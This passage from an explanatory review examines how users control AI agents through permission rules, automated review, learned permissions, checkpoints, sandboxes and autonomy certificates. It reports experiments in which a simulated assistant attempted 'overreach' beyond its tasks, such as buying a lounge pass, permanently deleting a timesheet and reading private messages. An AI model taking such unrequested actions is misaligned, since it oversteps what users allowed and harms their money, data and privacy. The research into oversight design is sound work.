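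The software also has to recognise which actions a rule covers. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Ting Yan built a system in which a language model reads each tool's name, description and inputs, and labels what the tool can do. On 100 tools it had not seen before, the model chose the same main label as human judges 90 per cent of the time, but matched their complete set of labels only 69 per cent of the time. When Yan simulated rules that blocked one type of action, the system missed 14 per cent of the tools it should have blocked and wrongly blocked 4 per cent of the others. The model also gave five of ten difficult tools different action labels when it classified them repeatedly.

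Yan deliberately chose many ambiguous and high-stakes tools, so error rates on ordinary tools may be lower. But someone who writes "never delete anything" could still understand their rule correctly and mispredict what the agent will do. Sending uncertain cases to the user reduced missed tools from 14 to 11 per cent but raised unnecessary interruptions from 4 to 7 per cent.

### What people did with their own rules

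In an August 2026 experiment, Yan tested whether rules that people write themselves protect them. Yan categorized every action by hand to keep labelling errors out of the experiment. The 113 participants lived in the US and did not work in software. Each supervised an assistant through a simulated day of email, travel and tidying up, with no real money or data at stake.

The assistant attempted 18 actions. Eleven were necessary for the day's tasks, such as booking a ride to the airport. The other seven were "overreach", or actions beyond those tasks, such as buying a lounge pass, permanently deleting an old timesheet or reading private messages.

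One group approved or refused each action. A second group had an automated reviewer, which let eight actions run and referred the other ten, including every one that overreached, to the participant. The third group wrote their own rules, choosing "do it automatically", "ask me first" or "never" for each of four types of action: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting something, and accessing private information.

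| | Approved each action | Automated review | Own rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 34 | 44 | 35 |
| Overreach blocked | 60% | 54% | 40% |
| Average number of prompts | 18 | 10 | 10.9 |
| Average time spent on decisions | 142 seconds | 120 seconds | 129 seconds, including writing the rules |

After statistical adjustment, the group with their own rules blocked 20.1 percentage points less overreach than the group that approved each action (95 per cent confidence interval 8.1 to 32.1). They also blocked 14.5 points less overreach than the automated-review group (3.2 to 25.8), but this difference was no longer statistically significant after Yan corrected for multiple comparisons. All three groups let the assistant complete most of the necessary actions.

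Participants settled few decisions in advance. They set 114 of 140 rules to "ask", 16 to "never" and 10 to "allow". As a result, 148 overreach actions went ahead, 133 because the participant approved a prompt and 15 automatically.

The rule-writers approved 67 per cent of the overreach they were asked about, compared with 40 per cent among people who reviewed each action. Being asked too often can't easily explain this, because the rule-writers saw fewer prompts. Stricter participants may have chosen "never" in their rules, leaving more permissive people to answer the prompts, but that can't account for the whole difference. Even when the count includes actions that the rules allowed or blocked automatically, 60 per cent of overreach went ahead in the rule-writing group, compared with 40 per cent in the other group. Perhaps the rule-writers relaxed because they felt they had already set limits,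 but the experiment doesn't show why they approved more.

Yan defined overreach as going beyond what the task required, whether or not it did harm, so approving it was not always a mistake. For example, all 31 rule-writers who saw a prompt about calling the airport to confirm their flight approved the call. Other approvals are harder to defend. Before the simulated day, participants said what an assistant should do in similar situations. The rule-writers later approved 24 of the 56 prompts they received for overreach of a kind they had said an assistant should never do.

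The prompts described each action in plain language, including the data, recipient or amount involved. Clear prompts therefore don't ensure that people refuse actions they never asked for.

The study has several limitations. Sessions lasted about 11 minutes, and the four categories were broad. The automated reviewer also flagged all the overreach, unlike the one Anthropic tested. Assignment was random at first, but Yan later added participants only to the group with their own rules. The result was similar in the original random sample, although only 16 people in that sample had written rules.

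### Choosing a setting and understanding it

Yan's results give little support to the idea that people understand settings better when they choose their own. Participants rated how clearly they understood what each decision allowed or denied, and those who wrote rules did not give reliably different ratings from the others. All three groups also reported high control, although they differed in what they blocked. The study didn't test understanding directly, since participants never had to predict what the assistant would do next.

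Many of the rule-writers could probably have predicted the assistant's behavior quite well. Those who chose "ask" for deletions had good reason to expect a prompt before the assistant deleted the timesheet, and they got one and approved it. Knowing that an agent will ask doesn't help a user decide whether to approve, so a user can understand an agent's autonomy level and still let it do something they never asked for.

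The rules also didn't let participants predict everything the agent would do. Five of the 18 actions fell outside the four categories and ran automatically, even if a participant chose "ask" for every category. Participants also might not have guessed that the rule for sending or publishing information covered a phone call to the airport.

Yan suggests that before users choose "ask", they should see examples of the actions they would later have to approve or deny, with an estimate of how often they would be asked. This would give users practice at the predictions they need to make. It would also show them that "ask" postpones a decision, which may not be obvious when it appears between "allow" and "never". In the experiment, "never" would have blocked all the unrequested access to private information without blocking any necessary action. Only 10 of the 35 participants chose it, though they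 couldn't have known what the assistant would try to do.

### Permissions that a system learns

Some researchers want software to learn a user's permissions from past decisions. *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents* asked 205 people to imagine training a personal assistant to share their data, in scenarios involving subjects such as health and finance. The researchers then built a system to predict these decisions. It gives a language model examples of the user's past decisions and combines this with collaborative filtering, which draws on the decisions of similar people.

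The system correctly predicted 85.1 per cent of users' decisions about access to data. Its accuracy was higher when it answered only if it was confident, and lower when it had no record of the user's choices, though a history of one to four requests was enough to improve it noticeably. The results do not cover actions such as deleting a file or sending an email.

Learned permissions could make an agent easier to predict in one respect. A user who expected the assistant to do what they would have chosen would be correct about 85 per cent of the time, without remembering any rules. But they wouldn't know which cases fell in the other 15 per cent, and they couldn't look up a rule to find out. Two people with the same setting could also get different behaviour, so advice from a colleague or a manual would be less useful.

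The effective autonomy level would also change as the system learned. Each approval, even one that a tired user gave without reading, could make the next prompt less likely. Participants often gave too much or too little permission, so past decisions are an imperfect record of what people want. Learned rules may also be hard to reverse. Michael and Roesner found that only six of the 21 proposals clearly let users change or withdraw permissions later. Two others update their rules from users' decisions but offer no way to prevent or undo the update.

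A system could avoid much of this by proposing a rule instead of silently applying one. For example, Yan suggests that after a user repeatedly approves messages to the same person, the system could offer to stop asking about that person but keep asking about new recipients. The user would then confirm a rule that they could read and remember. They would lose some convenience by having to make an extra decision, but the learned permission would become an ordinary setting.

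In *Janus*, Brigham, Bagdasarian and colleagues (2026) built a test environment for comparing permission designs, including some where AI helps the user decide. They tested six designs in three scenarios and found that user input can significantly improve privacy and security, but no design was best in every context. Simulated users made the decisions, so the results don't show whether real people would understand any of the designs.

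### Checking work in progress

Users can also check an agent's work partway through. Unlike a permission prompt, this check comes after the agent has carried out the steps. Its main benefit is catching mistakes before the agent builds on them.

Zhou and colleagues observed eight people, seven of whom disliked checking the agent's work only at the end. When something went wrong, they usually looked through the agent's steps from the beginning until they found the first error, told the agent how to fix it, and waited while it redid the work. The researchers used this pattern to calculate when an agent should pause for a check.

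The method needs estimates of how likely each step is to succeed and how long it takes to check a result, inspect a step and redo a step. It works backwards from the end of the task to find, for each possible starting point, the next checkpoint that minimises the expected total time from there. An early check adds time if the work is correct but saves time if it isn't.

For example, one task in their study had eight steps. Each step had an 87.5 per cent chance of success and took 20 seconds to redo. The chance that all eight would succeed was 0.875⁸, or about 34 per cent. If the first step goes wrong and the user checks only at the end, the agent has to redo all eight steps, which takes 160 seconds. If the user checks after four steps, the agent has to redo only those four, which takes 80 seconds. But the earlier check saves no repeated work if the mistake is in the last step.

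Zhou and colleagues tested their schedule on 48 people, who supervised simulated agents filling a shopping cart, editing an image and playing a cooking game. Compared with a single check at the end, the schedule reduced the average time per task from 265 to 229 seconds, or 13.5 per cent. It reduced the time by about 29 per cent when the mistake came early and about 2 per cent when the mistake came in the middle, but increased the time by 4.5 per cent when the mistake came late. Thirty-nine participants preferred the intermediate checks, seven preferred checking at the end, and two had no preference.

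The time savings may be smaller in practice because the comparisons appear to use only runs that contained a mistake. Based on the researchers' success rates, about a third of runs would have no mistakes, and extra checks in those runs only take up time. More accurate agents would also need fewer checks.

The study didn't test whether participants could predict when the agent would pause, and a schedule like this could make that harder. Some participants thought shopping was trivial and expected few checks, but the method scheduled checks according to the agent's actual error rate. Zhou and colleagues also envision a version that updates its estimates and asks less often as the agent proves reliable, so a user who had learned to expect frequent checks would be wrong. A product could help by marking the checkpoints on the plan before work begins and telling the user when they change.

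The method also counts only time, so it would treat a deleted spreadsheet as just a step to redo. Zhou and colleagues suggest that future versions account for losses other than time and require a check for high-stakes actions, however accurate the agent is. That check would have to come before a deletion.

### Limiting the harm of a wrong prediction

Backups and undo buttons protect users who have misjudged an agent, but don't correct the misjudgment. They may hide it if the user never learns that the agent deleted something. Yan suggests giving users a short countdown in which to cancel a reversible action, and an option to undo it afterwards. This interrupts users less than a prompt does, but a user who is away from the screen can't cancel in time.

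A sandbox helps users somewhat more in predicting what an agent will do. If it works properly, they can be confident that files outside the project folder are safe, though they still can't tell whether the agent will delete a file inside it. For users who don't want to learn a long list of rules, knowing the worst that could happen may be more useful than a rough idea of when the agent will ask. However, a tight boundary also blocks some useful work.

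### Autonomy certificates

Feng and colleagues propose that a third party certify an agent's autonomy level. An autonomy certificate would be a digital document stating the highest of their five levels at which an agent may operate, given its model, prompts, tools and environment. The certifier could be a government institute, a non-profit organisation or a company.

A developer would submit a working agent and an "autonomy case", an argument, supported by evidence, that the agent behaves at a particular autonomy level and no higher. The idea comes from safety cases, which explain why a system is safe to use in a particular context. The certifier would run its own private tests, then issue the certificate or ask for changes to the agent or the case.

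An independent check could catch products whose labels don't match their behaviour, but the certifier would need a better test than Feng and colleagues' assisted evaluation, which can give a reassuringly low level to a weak agent that never asks the user for input. A single maximum level would also show little about how an agent's autonomy varies between actions. For example, an L4 certificate wouldn't show whether the agent asks before deleting files.

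Autonomy is also hard to certify because users can change an agent's settings. A single certificate for all of Claude Code's modes would have to reflect bypass mode, in which the agent asks for almost no approvals, so it would be useless to someone in Manual mode. A separate certificate for each mode would be more informative, but users can also change an agent's behaviour with saved rules and sandboxes, so the certifier would have to test many combinations or leave some out.

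Developers would also have to renew certificates often. Feng and colleagues say that a change to an agent's specifications or environment can invalidate its certificate, though minor updates might go through a faster renewal process. The models and default settings of coding agents change within months. Users can also connect a new account or tool, and the developer may not know that the agent is now working under conditions the certifier never tested.

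Some of these problems matter less to the certificate's intended readers, who are mainly developers and other agents. It would be part of the agent's metadata, where other software could read it. Developers could use it to decide which risks to test for or which agents to combine. For example, a system of only L1 agents would do nothing, because each would be waiting for instructions. An ordinary user would need something different, such as a dated list of the actions the current version takes without asking.

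This research on permissions and certificates doesn't establish whether any law or standard from 2025 or 2026 requires makers to tell users an agent's autonomy level. Such a requirement could exist even though the research literature doesn't mention one, so finding out would take a review of the legal texts. A requirement to disclose a single level would have the same weakness as a single-level certificate. To help users predict what an agent will do, makers would have to disclose which actions it takes without asking and whether a person or an AI model approves the rest, and tell users when an update changes either.
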